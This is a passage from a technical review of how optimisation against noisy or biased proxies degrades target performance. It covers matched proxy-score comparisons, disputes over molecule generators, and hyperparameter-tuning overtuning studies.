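When a factorial experiment shows that strengthening the search made the target worse, there are two possible reasons. High proxy scores may be unreliable for all candidates, in which case any method that reaches them will do badly. Or the search may have found unusual candidates that are worse than others with the same proxy score, in which case a different algorithm might avoid them. Unlike cell averages, a comparison of solutions with equal proxy scores can distinguish these explanations.

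A related comparison matches solutions on target quality and varies the objective. Two proxies can lead to equally good solutions that differ in other respects, such as how well they tolerate small changes. These differences show how each objective affected the solution beyond its quality.

### Equal proxy score, different searches

The reference for this comparison is a sample of random candidates. Let r(s) be the average target score of random candidates whose proxy score is s, and let a(s) be the average for solutions with the same proxy score that a search has found. The average gap for the searched solutions is then

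s − a(s) = [s − r(s)] + [r(s) − a(s)]

The gap for ordinary candidates with score s is s − r(s), which comes from the proxy. The search adds r(s) − a(s) to that gap.

In best-of-n, a winner with a proxy score of 80 is, on average, exactly as good as any other random candidate that scores 80, so drawing more candidates can do harm only by raising the winning score. Adaptive searches are different because they build new candidates from earlier high scorers. If an early candidate scores well because of a flaw in the simulator, the candidates built from it will tend to exploit the same flaw, even if most random candidates with the same score don't.

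Leaving out the random reference can make a result impossible to interpret. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares training-data transformations proposed by language models with ones found by brute force. In one image-classification setting, brute force achieved the highest average selection score but the lowest average result after retraining. The paper attributes this to brute force picking the maximum of thousands of noisy scores, while the language models proposed only 10 to 270 candidates and so had fewer chances to pick an overrated one. But the language models may also have proposed better candidates. The paper acknowledges that separating the two explanations would require a control it did not run, in which a small random subset of the brute-force candidates is retrained without using the proxy to choose among them.

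### Equal quality, different objectives

When the target scores are equal by construction, a study has to measure a different outcome, such as the loss under small changes, the score from an independent evaluator, or a property that no objective included.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compares controllers for a simulated walking humanoid. Evolution strategies maximise the average performance of many slightly altered copies of a controller, while a genetic algorithm scores each controller as it is. Among controllers that performed about equally well, those from evolution strategies were much more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, and also more robust than those from a standard policy-gradient method.

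The objective is probably the cause, since averaging scores over altered copies rewards solutions that tolerate alteration. But the algorithms also differed. A cleaner test would run the same algorithm twice, scoring each controller alone in one run and averaging scores over its altered copies in the other. It would then compare controllers of equal performance.

### Carrying out the comparison

The experimenter chooses the score to match on and the outcome to compare, then collects solutions found by search and random candidates for the same task. One method is to sort both groups into narrow bins by proxy score and compare average target scores within each bin. Another is to pair each solution found by search with the random candidate whose proxy score is nearest, and drop pairs whose proxy scores differ by more than a limit set in advance.

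The next table shows invented results for 200 searched solutions and for the 595 random candidates that scored at least 60 on the proxy.

| Proxy score | Random candidates | Searched solutions | Average target, random | Average target, searched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | 400 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 65–70 | 150 | 30 | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| 70–75 | 40 | 60 | 61 | 58 | −3 |
| 75–80 | 5 | 60 | 63 | 57 | −6 |
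| 80–85 | 0 | 40 | none | 52 | unknown |

Searched solutions and random candidates both average 56.2 on the target, although the searched solutions have much higher proxy scores. Within the four proxy-score bins that contain both groups, searched solutions average 3.6 points lower on the target than random candidates, with each bin weighted by its number of searched solutions. This average excludes the 40 searched solutions in the top bin, a fifth of the total, because no random candidate scored that high.

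The uncertainty also grows towards the top of the table. If target scores within a bin have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 in the 70–75 bin and 3.7 in the 75–80 bin, so the largest difference is among the least certain. These standard errors assume that the solutions are independent. If the searched solutions came from only ten runs, the standard errors may be too small, and the experimenter should resample whole runs to estimate them.

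Bins also need to be narrow. Random candidates become rarer as the score rises, so in a wide bin they cluster near the lower edge, while searched solutions may cluster near the upper edge. Comparing the two groups' average proxy scores within each bin shows whether their scores differ.

Comparing solutions at only one matched level can mislead, even when the bins are narrow. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares the robustness of image classifiers that reached equal accuracy through different training. At one matched accuracy level, three seeds of the same method differed by 4.3 percentage points in robustness. At lower levels, the gap between methods ranged from −1.5 to +2.4 points depending on the seed, so a comparison using one seed at one level could have favoured either method. At the highest levels, every gap was within half a point of zero.

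### Matching on a score that the search has changed

Statisticians warn against holding constant a variable that the treatment has affected, because doing so removes part of the treatment's effect. The proxy score is such a variable, because a search raises it.

In the worked example with normal errors, going from 10 draws to 1,000 roughly doubles the expected gap. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a candidate with a proxy score of 3 has an average target score of 1.5, whether it was selected from 10 draws or 1,000. A comparison matched on proxy score would therefore show no effect of search. The matched difference measures only the harm that remains once the scores are equal, so the experimenter should report the unmatched difference as well.

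Matching solutions across different tasks causes a further bias. Suppose a weak search reaches a proxy score of 80 only on easy tasks, while a strong search also reaches it on hard ones. Solutions matched at 80 come from different mixtures of tasks, so the difference between them may reflect the tasks rather than the searches. Matching within each task avoids this.

Matching on target quality has a similar weakness. If one proxy produces an acceptable solution in 90 of 100 runs and another in only 5, the comparison is between typical results of the first and rare successes of the second. It can still describe how those solutions differ, but anyone choosing between the proxies also needs to know that the second failed in 95 runs.

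### Regression to the mean

A noisy score tends to overstate solutions that stand out from their group. Let μ be a group's average and R the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. If the scores and the noise are normal, a solution with a measured score of m has an expected true score of

μ + R(m − μ)

Suppose solutions from one objective average 70 on the target, solutions from another average 50, and R is 0.8 for both. Among solutions with a measured score of 75, the expected true scores are 74 and 70. Matching on the measured score therefore leaves a difference of 4 points, which could be mistaken for an effect of the objective on some other outcome. Measuring the target again after matching shows whether the groups are equal on it.

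Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gives an example of how much scores can change on a second measurement. CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 reward functions, which gave a learning agent points for events such as picking up an object. A reward function's score was how well agents learned two tasks with it, averaged over three training runs per task. Metoyer then retested the top three from each search with ten new seeds per task.

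| Search | Score during search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The CMA-ES finalists led by 0.12 on average during the search and trailed by 0.07 afterwards. The fall in their scores is consistent with the optimiser's curse. The rise in the other three finalists' scores is harder to explain, because choosing the best of 120 noisy scores should have inflated their search scores too. The two searches used different seeds at both stages, so differences in seed difficulty may explain some of the change. Metoyer warns that a single run of each search can't rank the methods. Even so, pairing these candidates by their search scores would have matched them badly.

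### No overlap at high scores

The comparison is hardest at the high scores where it matters most, because random candidates almost never reach the scores that a strong search does. Finding 50 random candidates with matching scores takes about 500,000 proxy evaluations if one in 10,000 scores that high, and about 50 million if one in a million does. Only those 50 need a target measurement, so the comparison is feasible with a fast learned proxy but often not with a simulator.

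Extrapolating the random sample's trend to higher scores is risky because heavy-tailed errors can reverse it there. It is safer to use solutions from earlier in the search, when its scores still overlapped with the random ones, and to limit the conclusion to that range. Comparing two strong searches at the same score can also show that one finds worse solutions than the other, though both may be worse than random candidates with that score would be.

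### The dispute over molecule generators

Matching on the proxy score settled much of a dispute in drug design. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) examined programs that generate molecules to maximise the score of a classifier that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. For each of three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, they split the known molecules into two halves and trained three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Each forest's score is the share of its trees that predict activity.

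| Classifier | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation model | First half | The generator maximises its score |
| Model control | First half, different random seed | Reveals errors specific to one trained model |
| Data control | Second half | Reveals errors specific to one set of data |

They ran three generators against the optimisation model, ten times each. The first was a genetic algorithm that mutates and combines molecular graphs. The second was an LSTM, a neural network that writes molecules as text and learns from its own best attempts. The third moved a swarm of points through a learned numerical map of molecules. The optimisation score rose steadily, but the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell.

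Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the particular model and its training data. They argued that a molecule that is active for real chemical reasons should score well under all three classifiers. They advised ending the search when the control scores stop rising, which requires holding back a large part of the data.

The experiment varied the generator and the length of the search, and used one fixed objective for each protein. It had no sample of molecules that scored highly on the objective but came from outside the search, so nobody could tell whether the generators had caused the classifiers to disagree or whether the classifiers would have disagreed on any molecule with such a score.

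Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, supplied that sample by setting aside a tenth of the molecules before training any classifier. They then enlarged this set tenfold with close chemical variants to get smoother estimates. The variants needed no laboratory measurements because they only wanted to compare the classifiers' scores with one another.

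The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. The average difference between the optimisation score and the data control score grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules on all three proteins. For EGFR, the best held-out molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. A generator that found only ordinary molecules with such optimisation scores would therefore also have shown a large gap between the two scores.

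The datasets help to explain the disagreement. They contained 842 molecules for EGFR (only 40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset and split the rest in half, so each EGFR classifier learned from about 18 active molecules. Two such classifiers can have similar overall accuracy and still give their highest scores to different molecules.

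Langevin and colleagues then matched molecules on the optimisation score, dividing its range into 25 equal bins. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores from held-out molecules in the same bin. From these draws they calculated an interval that should contain 95% of the control scores if generated molecules scored like held-out ones from the same bin. The generated molecules' control scores did not fall below this interval.

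They also checked Renz and colleagues' second piece of evidence, that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. For EGFR and DRD2, the top 5% of held-out molecules showed a large bias of the same kind, with no generator involved.

### How much the matched comparison settled

The held-out molecules show that Renz and colleagues could not infer exploitation from the gap alone. They do not rule out exploitation, and Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they attribute the gap to the classifiers instead of the generators. Their test is too lenient to support this stronger conclusion, because it compares curves of each run's average score with an interval for individual molecules. If individual control scores normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.45 with an average of 0.20, a generator whose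 molecules averaged 0.10 would pass, even though it had halved the average. An interval for the average would have been a stricter test.

Matching also requires the two sets to overlap in score. The EGFR reference stops at an optimisation score of about 0.6, so the held-out set has no counterpart for any generated molecule that scored higher.

The result also does not rule out search strength as a cause. The disagreement between classifiers grew with the optimisation score, and a stronger search reaches higher scores, so searching less would have reduced the disagreement even if the generators had added nothing to it. Some of the dispute arises because Renz and colleagues described a gap that grows as the search proceeds, whereas Langevin and colleagues asked whether that gap is larger than the score alone would predict.

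Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For a protein called ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but changed the random forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three molecules in each final branch instead of one. On both tasks, the same three generators produced molecules whose control scores stayed close to their optimisation scores.

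This is the best evidence in the dispute that the objective matters, because the gap on JAK2 nearly disappeared when the classifier changed. But the starting molecules changed too. Renz and colleagues had started the generators from a random sample of ChEMBL, a large public database of molecules, while Langevin and colleagues started them from the held-out set. Langevin and colleagues argued that generators should begin with molecules like those the classifiers learned from, since otherwise the experiment builds in a shift between training and use. This is reasonable, but the new starting molecules may account for part of the improvement. Running both classifiers from both starting populations would show how much each change contributed.

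Agreement between classifiers did not make the molecules useful, either. In the new tasks, the LSTM produced structures that a chemist would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. All the classifiers used the same kind of structural fingerprint to describe molecules, so the control scores may have missed problems that the fingerprint does not capture. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a later review, still lists exploiting spurious correlations in the score as a risk of these generators.

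### A simulated assay with a known target

Neither side measured whether the generated molecules were active. Making and testing them would have been slow and expensive, so Gendreau, Turk and colleagues at the drug-design company Iktos invented a target in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023). They adapted the code from Renz and colleagues, replacing the laboratory assay with a specially initialised neural network. This network returns a value for any molecule, and they treat that value as the truth.

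Gendreau and colleagues then simulated a drug project with either one or two properties as the goal. They trained logistic regression and random forest predictors on a small initial sample of molecules, ran generators to maximise the predictions, selected the molecules that appeared to meet the requirements, and looked up their true values. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had excellent estimated accuracy. They expected more trouble with several properties, because the initial sample may contain no molecule that meets every requirement, and the predictor then has to extrapolate.

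Because the target is known, a false positive here is a real failure, whereas in both earlier studies it could be just a disagreement between two fallible models. The cause of the failure is still unclear, because picking the highest predictions from a random library also produces false positives, by favouring molecules whose values the model overestimates. The test is whether generated molecules are worse than random ones with the same predicted values. A simulator makes this comparison easy because it can score as many random molecules as the experimenter wants. However, a neural network with chosen initial weights may be easier or harder to predict than a real protein, and the prediction errors may follow a different pattern.

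### Docking scores under several algorithms

*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* compares published results for four algorithms that shared the same objective, maximising docking alone, with new results for Saturn, a generator that also had other goals. All the molecules in the table passed the same docking threshold for one protein. Drug-likeness is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

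| Algorithm | Objective | Evaluations | Average molecular weight | Average drug-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGA | Docking | 400,000 | 521 | 0.32 |
| SyntheMol | Docking | 100,000 | 458 | 0.45 |
| FGFN | Docking | 400,000 | 549 | 0.22 |
| RGFN | Docking | 400,000 | 526 | 0.23 |
| Saturn | Docking and a synthesis route | 1,000 | 442 | 0.36 |
| Saturn | The above, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis | 1,000 | 368 | 0.70 |

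Of the four docking-only algorithms, GraphGA edits molecular graphs, FGFN joins fragments, and SyntheMol and RGFN combine building blocks through known chemical reactions. Despite these differences, all four produced heavy molecules with low drug-likeness, though SyntheMol's were somewhat better. When Saturn optimised docking alone, it matched their best scores after 10,000 evaluations, a fortieth as many as they used, but its best molecules had the same faults.

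This suggests that the objective is the main cause, but the comparison has no random reference. Larger molecules can make more contacts with a protein, so the best-docking molecules in an ordinary library may also be heavy. If they are, the generators found the kind of molecule that scores well in docking and added no further distortion.

The two Saturn rows are a better-controlled comparison of objectives, because they used the same algorithm, budget and docking threshold. Adding drug-likeness and ease of synthesis to the objective nearly doubled drug-likeness and cut the average weight by 75. It also cut the number of distinct molecules that passed the threshold from about 49 per run to 4. Drug-likeness is not an independent measure here, because it was part of the objective in the last row and takes weight into account. A shared threshold is also a loose match, because molecules that pass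 it can have quite different docking scores. A stricter test would pair molecules by docking score and compare them on a property that neither objective contained.

### Gradient search at equal proxy score

An informal experiment with small neural networks compared local search with random sampling at nearly equal proxy scores. The target was a network with ten inputs, trained on random data to make its surface irregular. The proxy was a network of the same design, trained on the target's values at 50 random points. The experimenters drew a million random points, then moved each one uphill on the proxy by 50 steps of gradient ascent. They compared original and moved points whose proxy scores were within 0.01 of a given value, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

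At equal proxy scores, the moved points had lower target values than the random ones. The experimenters then trained the proxy to match the target's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. The result reversed, and the moved points had higher target values than random points with the same proxy score. They also checked the method by choosing the best of 100 random points. As the theory predicts, these points were no different from other random points with the same score.

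A short calculation suggests why the two proxies gave opposite results. Write the proxy as p = q + e, where q is the target and e is the error. A small step of size η up the proxy's slope changes the target by

η ∇q · (∇q + ∇e)

where ∇ denotes the slope in every direction. If the slopes of target and error are unrelated on average, the real share of the proxy gain is 1/(1 + k²), where k is the typical steepness of the error relative to the target's. For selection among random candidates, the real share in the simple noise model is 1/(1 + s²), where s is the size of the error relative to the target's spread. Local search therefore depends on how steep the error is, and random selection depends on how large it is.

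| Error | Relative size s | Relative steepness k | Real share, random selection | Real share, first local step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ripples | 0.2 | 2 | 96% | 20% |
| Broad distortion | 2 | 0.2 | 20% | 96% |

A proxy fitted to a few values can be roughly right everywhere and still slope the wrong way between the points it was fitted to, which resembles the ripples, while a proxy fitted to slopes can be far from the true values and still slope in the right direction. This could explain both results, though the experiment did not test it directly.

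At equal proxy scores, moving from random sampling to local search lowered the target under one proxy and raised it under the other. The effect of the search type therefore depends on the objective, and local search is neither more exploitative nor safer in general.

The experiment has limits as a guide to black-box optimisation. Gradient ascent uses slopes that a black-box optimiser doesn't have access to, although an evolutionary search that makes small changes and keeps the improvements also tends to climb locally. The second proxy also learned from ten times as many numbers per point as the first, because a slope in ten dimensions consists of ten numbers. Because the comparison holds the proxy score fixed, it doesn't show whether the moved points were better or worse than their starting points.

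An experimenter with a black-box proxy can still check which situation is more likely before running a long search, by measuring the target for some random pairs of candidates and some pairs that differ by one small edit. If the proxy usually ranks the random pairs correctly but does little better than chance on the others, a search that works by small edits will probably do worse on the target than random sampling at the same proxy score.

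## Results from hyperparameter tuning

The studies of molecule generators had to assess failure without data on whether the molecules worked. In hyperparameter tuning, the target is the error on fresh data, which is easy to measure. Researchers can record both this error and the validation error, which serves as the proxy, for every trained model. They can then hide the target from the search and replay the search later at any smaller budget.

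Tuning also lets an experimenter vary the quality of the proxy without changing the target. The simplest proxy is a holdout score, where the model trains on, say, 80% of the data and is scored on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, uses each part once for validation, and averages the five scores. Repeating this with five different splits gives a steadier score but requires training 25 models per candidate.

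*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is the best-known early warning that tuning can overfit the validation score. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, validation performance on synthetic data kept improving while test performance got worse. The evidence from real data was thinner. A kernel method with many adjustable parameters could beat a simpler version in validation but lose to it on test data. Both versions were scored the same way, but the extra parameters gave the search more room to exploit noise in the score.

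### How often tuning goes too far

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, all either random searches or fixed grids that can be replayed as random searches. They mainly measured relative overtuning, the decline from peak as a share of the search's largest gain. Excluding the 38.5% of runs that barely improved, about 60% showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, overtuning was so severe that the search ended with a setting no better than the first one it tried.

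The 10% figure may understate the harm, because the analysis leaves out runs whose largest gain is zero. These include runs where every later leader was worse than the first setting, so searching only did damage.

The collections also differed widely:

| Collection | What it tuned | Candidates per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
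| LCBench | Neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Larger neural networks on 18 tasks | 1,300 or more | Minimal |
| Reshuffling | 4 learning algorithms on 10 classification datasets | 500 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| TabRepo | Several learning algorithms on 175 datasets | Up to about 200 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |

The pooled percentages depend heavily on which collections have the most runs. FCNet contributes 16 and the reshuffling collection 14,400.

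The three collections with the largest searches had the least overtuning, so a large search budget is not enough to cause it. The table does not show why these collections had less, because they also differ from the others in their data, metrics and learning algorithms.

### The objective, the search and the learner

The reshuffling collection allows a better comparison. It crosses four learning algorithms, three metrics, three data sizes and four validation methods, with ten repeats on each of ten datasets. Within each repeat, random search tries the same 500 settings under every validation method, so switching from a holdout to cross-validation changes only the proxy.

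Schneider and colleagues fitted two mixed models to these runs, one for whether any overtuning occurred and one for its relative size when it did. They fitted a third model to the final regret, measured against the best candidate seen. The table converts the coefficients into multipliers, assuming the logarithms are natural. The regret column is in hundredths of the metric, or percentage points for accuracy.

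| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size, where there is some | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout to five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 | −0.6 |
| Holdout to repeated cross-validation | × 0.62 | × 0.61 | −0.7 |
| 500 examples to 5,000 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 | −1.0 |
| Accuracy to log loss | × 1.25 | × 0.46 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy to ROC AUC | × 2.06 | × 0.80 | +1.2 |
| 100 evaluations to 500 | × 1.45 | × 1.12 | not modelled |
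| Elastic Net to neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Elastic Net to CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 14.8 | +0.7 |

In the reference case, an Elastic Net (a penalised linear model) is tuned for accuracy with a holdout and 500 examples. The fitted chance of overtuning is about 27% after 100 evaluations and 34% after 500. With repeated cross-validation, which is a better proxy than the holdout, the chance after 500 evaluations is about 25%, slightly lower than after 100 evaluations with the holdout.

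Validation method and data size, which changed the objective, had clearly larger effects than the budget on the size of the decline. The factors were closer in their effects on how often a decline occurred. Multiplying the budget by five raised the odds of a decline by 45%, while going back from repeated cross-validation to a holdout would raise them by 62%. Over the whole run the fitted odds roughly double, a larger increase than either change to the objective produces, but that range starts at a single evaluation, where a decline is impossible. The ranking of the factors therefore depends on the range considered, as it does with variance shares.

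The comparison also holds the number of evaluations equal, but not the compute they use. A team could score 500 settings with a holdout using the compute needed to score 20 by repeated cross-validation. The published models do not show which approach would give the better final setting.

The comparisons in the data-size and metric rows are less well controlled than those in the validation-method rows. More data makes the search's score steadier but also trains a better model. Changing the metric changes the target as well as the proxy, since the test error uses the same metric. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, made declines a little more frequent and much smaller. ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, made declines more frequent and raised the regret.

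The learning algorithm, which determines what the candidates are, has the largest multipliers. It is separate from both the objective and the strength of the search. CatBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, has far worse relative overtuning than the neural network but smaller regret. This is probably because tuning CatBoost gains little, which inflates the ratio.

The effect of the budget levels off, with the fitted odds peaking at about 380 evaluations. In a random search without ties, candidate number t has a 1/t chance of becoming the new leader. On average, a search has about five leaders in its first 100 evaluations and only one or two new ones in the next 400. A decline can begin only when the leader changes, so the scarcity of later changes may explain why the effect levels off.

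Schneider and colleagues left out interaction terms to keep their models simple, so their analysis cannot show whether a longer search does more harm under a holdout than under cross-validation. The collection contains the data to test this. Their plots suggest a different interaction, between the learning algorithm and the validation method, because CatBoost's heavy overtuning under a holdout largely disappears with better validation.

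### Two attempts at a remedy

One way to weaken the search is to stop it early. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) proposes a stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation and reports cases in which test error was lower at the stopping point than at the end of the search. This overfitting can occur when validation and test errors are only weakly correlated among the best settings, so reducing validation error further may not reduce test error.

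Schneider and colleagues added an early-stopping rule to HEBO, a Bayesian optimiser. The rule ends the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the best configuration's validation score. It reduced the odds of overtuning at the end of the search by about 42% and the relative size of overtuning by about 24%. But early stopping worsened final test performance nearly as often as it improved it, because some runs stopped before a decline and others before a real improvement. Overtuning measures only the decline from the peak, so it doesn't count the improvements that stopping early prevented.

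The other remedy changes the objective by drawing a new validation split for every candidate. With a holdout and ROC AUC, this cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and the regret by 0.6 points, even though it widened the gap by 5.5 points. Averaged over all metrics and validation methods, it slightly increased overtuning and left the regret unchanged. Drawing new splits prevents the same settings from benefiting from one lucky set of examples throughout the search. This helps most when the validation score comes from a single small sample.

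### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) compared random search with SMAC3, another Bayesian optimiser, on 64 datasets. Each method had 100 repetitions of 250 evaluations, and the search chose the learning algorithm as well as its settings. The objective in the main experiment was always a holdout score.

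They divide the gap into two parts. Selection-based overfitting is the optimiser's curse, which affects any search. Adaptive overfitting comes from using earlier scores to decide what to try next. To isolate the adaptive part, they average the gap over all candidates proposed at a given step, not just those that took the lead. For random search this average should stay near zero. If it rises under Bayesian optimisation, the optimiser is proposing settings whose validation scores overstate their performance.

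The average rose significantly on 25 of 29 two-class datasets, 16 of 19 datasets with more classes, and 3 of 16 regression datasets. On the Adult dataset, which had 500 validation examples out of 48,842 records, late proposals had an average gap of about 0.8 percentage points. The setting that Bayesian optimisation finally selected had a gap of 2.2 points. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced these gaps to 0.5 and 1.3 points.

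Bayesian optimisation's validation scores overstated test performance more than random search's did, but its settings still performed slightly better on the test data. Anyone who chose the optimiser with the smaller gap between validation and test scores would therefore choose random search, which found worse settings.

The rising average does not show that Bayesian optimisation finds worse settings than random search at the same validation score. If the best setting so far is overrated, proposals near it will often be overrated too, but random candidates from the same region might be just as overrated. Comparing settings from the two methods with equal validation scores would settle this, and Schröder and colleagues recorded the scores needed.

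The results from the reshuffling collection are broadly consistent with theirs. In runs of 250 evaluations scored by ROC AUC, SMAC3 widened the gap by 0.4 points compared with random search, and HEBO widened it by 0.2, which was not statistically significant. Replacing a holdout with repeated cross-validation narrowed the gap by 4.4 points, more than ten times either figure. Both optimisers made overtuning slightly more frequent (SMAC3 raised its odds by 21% and HEBO by 9%) but about a quarter smaller when it occurred.

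HEBO also reduced regret by 0.2 points, which Schneider and colleagues interpret as a sign that HEBO finds settings that generalise better. This is weak evidence because regret is measured against the best candidate seen, so a search that tries many nearly identical settings will have a small regret even if they are all mediocre.

### Experiments that crossed noise with the optimiser

In a smaller experiment on four datasets, Schröder and colleagues varied the objective and the search together. They fixed the training set at 1,000 examples, changed the number of validation examples from 100 to 10,000, and ran both optimisers at each size. On Adult, the gap for the setting chosen by Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as the gap for random search when there were 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as large when there were 5,000. Results were similar on the other three datasets.

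The ratio grows because random search's gap shrinks faster than Bayesian optimisation's as the proxy improves. A plausible explanation is that random search produces few very good settings, and these differ enough in true quality to be distinguished with a large validation set. Bayesian optimisation produces many that are almost equally good, so even a little noise can change which one is selected. Selecting the wrong one lowers true quality only slightly, which would explain how the gap can persist even when test results are better.

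Agbaria (2026), in *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, crossed two tasks, two optimisers and four small language models, with 30 repetitions of 30 evaluations each. The final gap averaged 0.2 points on the task with 8,980 validation examples and just under 0.9 on the task with 1,257. The sums of squares in the thesis imply that Bayesian optimisation widened the gap by about 0.06 points on the first task and 0.42 on the second.

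Measured in points, the optimiser's effect was seven times as large on the task with fewer examples. The tasks differed much less in ratios, with Bayesian optimisation multiplying the gap by about 1.4 on one and 1.6 on the other. This is close to the normal model, in which the gap is the product of proxy error and search strength. The interaction in points just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The tasks also differ in subject and training data, and Agbaria notes that the results violate the assumptions of the analysis of variance, so this evidence is only suggestive.

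Agbaria found that Bayesian optimisation made the average decline larger, about 0.34 points against 0.22 on the smaller task, and remarked that this seems inconsistent with Schneider and colleagues' findings. But the two measures differ, because Schneider and colleagues looked only at runs with a decline and divided the decline by the search's gain. A search that gains more can have a larger decline in points but a smaller relative decline.

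### Why studies disagree about the budget

Fabris and Freitas (2019), in *Analysing the Overfit of the Auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, ran Auto-sklearn, which chooses and tunes learning algorithms automatically, on 17 datasets. They found no significant link between the number of iterations and the size of the gap. The gap was common on datasets with 1,000 examples or fewer. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025) used a similar method and found no evidence that adapting the search space to each dataset reduced the overfitting.

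Schröder and colleagues point out that the earlier study had only one run per dataset, and that Auto-sklearn combines several of its best models at the end, which probably averages out some of their individual luck. A correlation across 17 datasets would also have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, and differences between datasets could easily hide a modest effect of the budget. Schröder and colleagues tracked the gap within each dataset and averaged over 100 repetitions, so they could detect a rise of less than a point.

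*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on a public leaderboard, and a separate test set, used once, decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It was observational and did not control the number of attempts or the noise in the leaderboard, so the result describes typical competitions and cannot show what a stronger search would have done. One explanation in the literature is that models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, in which case a thousand entries offer far fewer chances of a lucky high score than a thousand independent ones would.

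*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much a researcher gains by choosing the setting with the best test score instead of the best validation score. This gain is the regret against the best candidate seen. With 30 random settings per run, the two rules tied in 41% and 48% of runs on two image benchmarks, almost always because they picked the same setting. On a paraphrase-detection task, they tied in only 13% of runs. The average regret was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

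They repeated one case with 100 settings per run and with the training, validation and test sets increased to 10,000 examples each. The share of ties hardly changed (53% against 57%). Testing more settings should reduce the number of ties and a larger validation set should increase it, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

The studies therefore disagree mostly because they measured different things. The gap tends to grow with the budget, at least when a study has enough repetitions to detect it. The decline from peak becomes more frequent at first, and then its frequency levels off. The target often improves or stays level, and a competition or benchmark ranking may show no harm.

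### When the error is not sampling noise

Validation error is an unusually good proxy. It normally uses the same formula as the target and the same kind of data, so before any selection it differs from the target mostly because of sampling noise, which more data reduces. More data would not correct a docking score that leaves out solubility. Tuning results are therefore weak evidence about proxies that omit part of the target.

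Validation scores can be a poor guide for choosing between models when the test data differ from the training data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tuned models for molecules, proteins and drug responses, then tested them on data unlike the training set. On the molecular tasks, validation ranked the models reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.77. The correlation was −0.10 on one protein task, where every variant in the test set was fitter than the best variant in the training set.

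Nagarsekar and colleagues also compared three searches of 48 evaluations each. On the protein task, the models chosen by random search had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the true fitness values, compared with 0.30 and 0.31 for two Bayesian optimisers. On the molecular tasks, the three searches were nearly equal. The differences on the protein task are within the variation between runs, so they do not show that stronger search did harm, but it did not help either. Better models were available, since the best of a fixed pool of 48 candidates had a test error about 10% below that of the model selected on validation data. More validation examples from the same weak variants would not have helped to find it, because they would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

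## Results from engineering, scientific design and program search

In engineering and program search, the proxy is usually a coarse simulation, a learned model or a set of tests. Its errors mostly stay fixed, unlike the sampling noise in hyperparameter tuning, so a long search can keep exploiting them. Measuring the target also takes a lot of resources, so many studies have only a few runs and change several things at once.

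### Proxy accuracy crossed with reliance on the proxy

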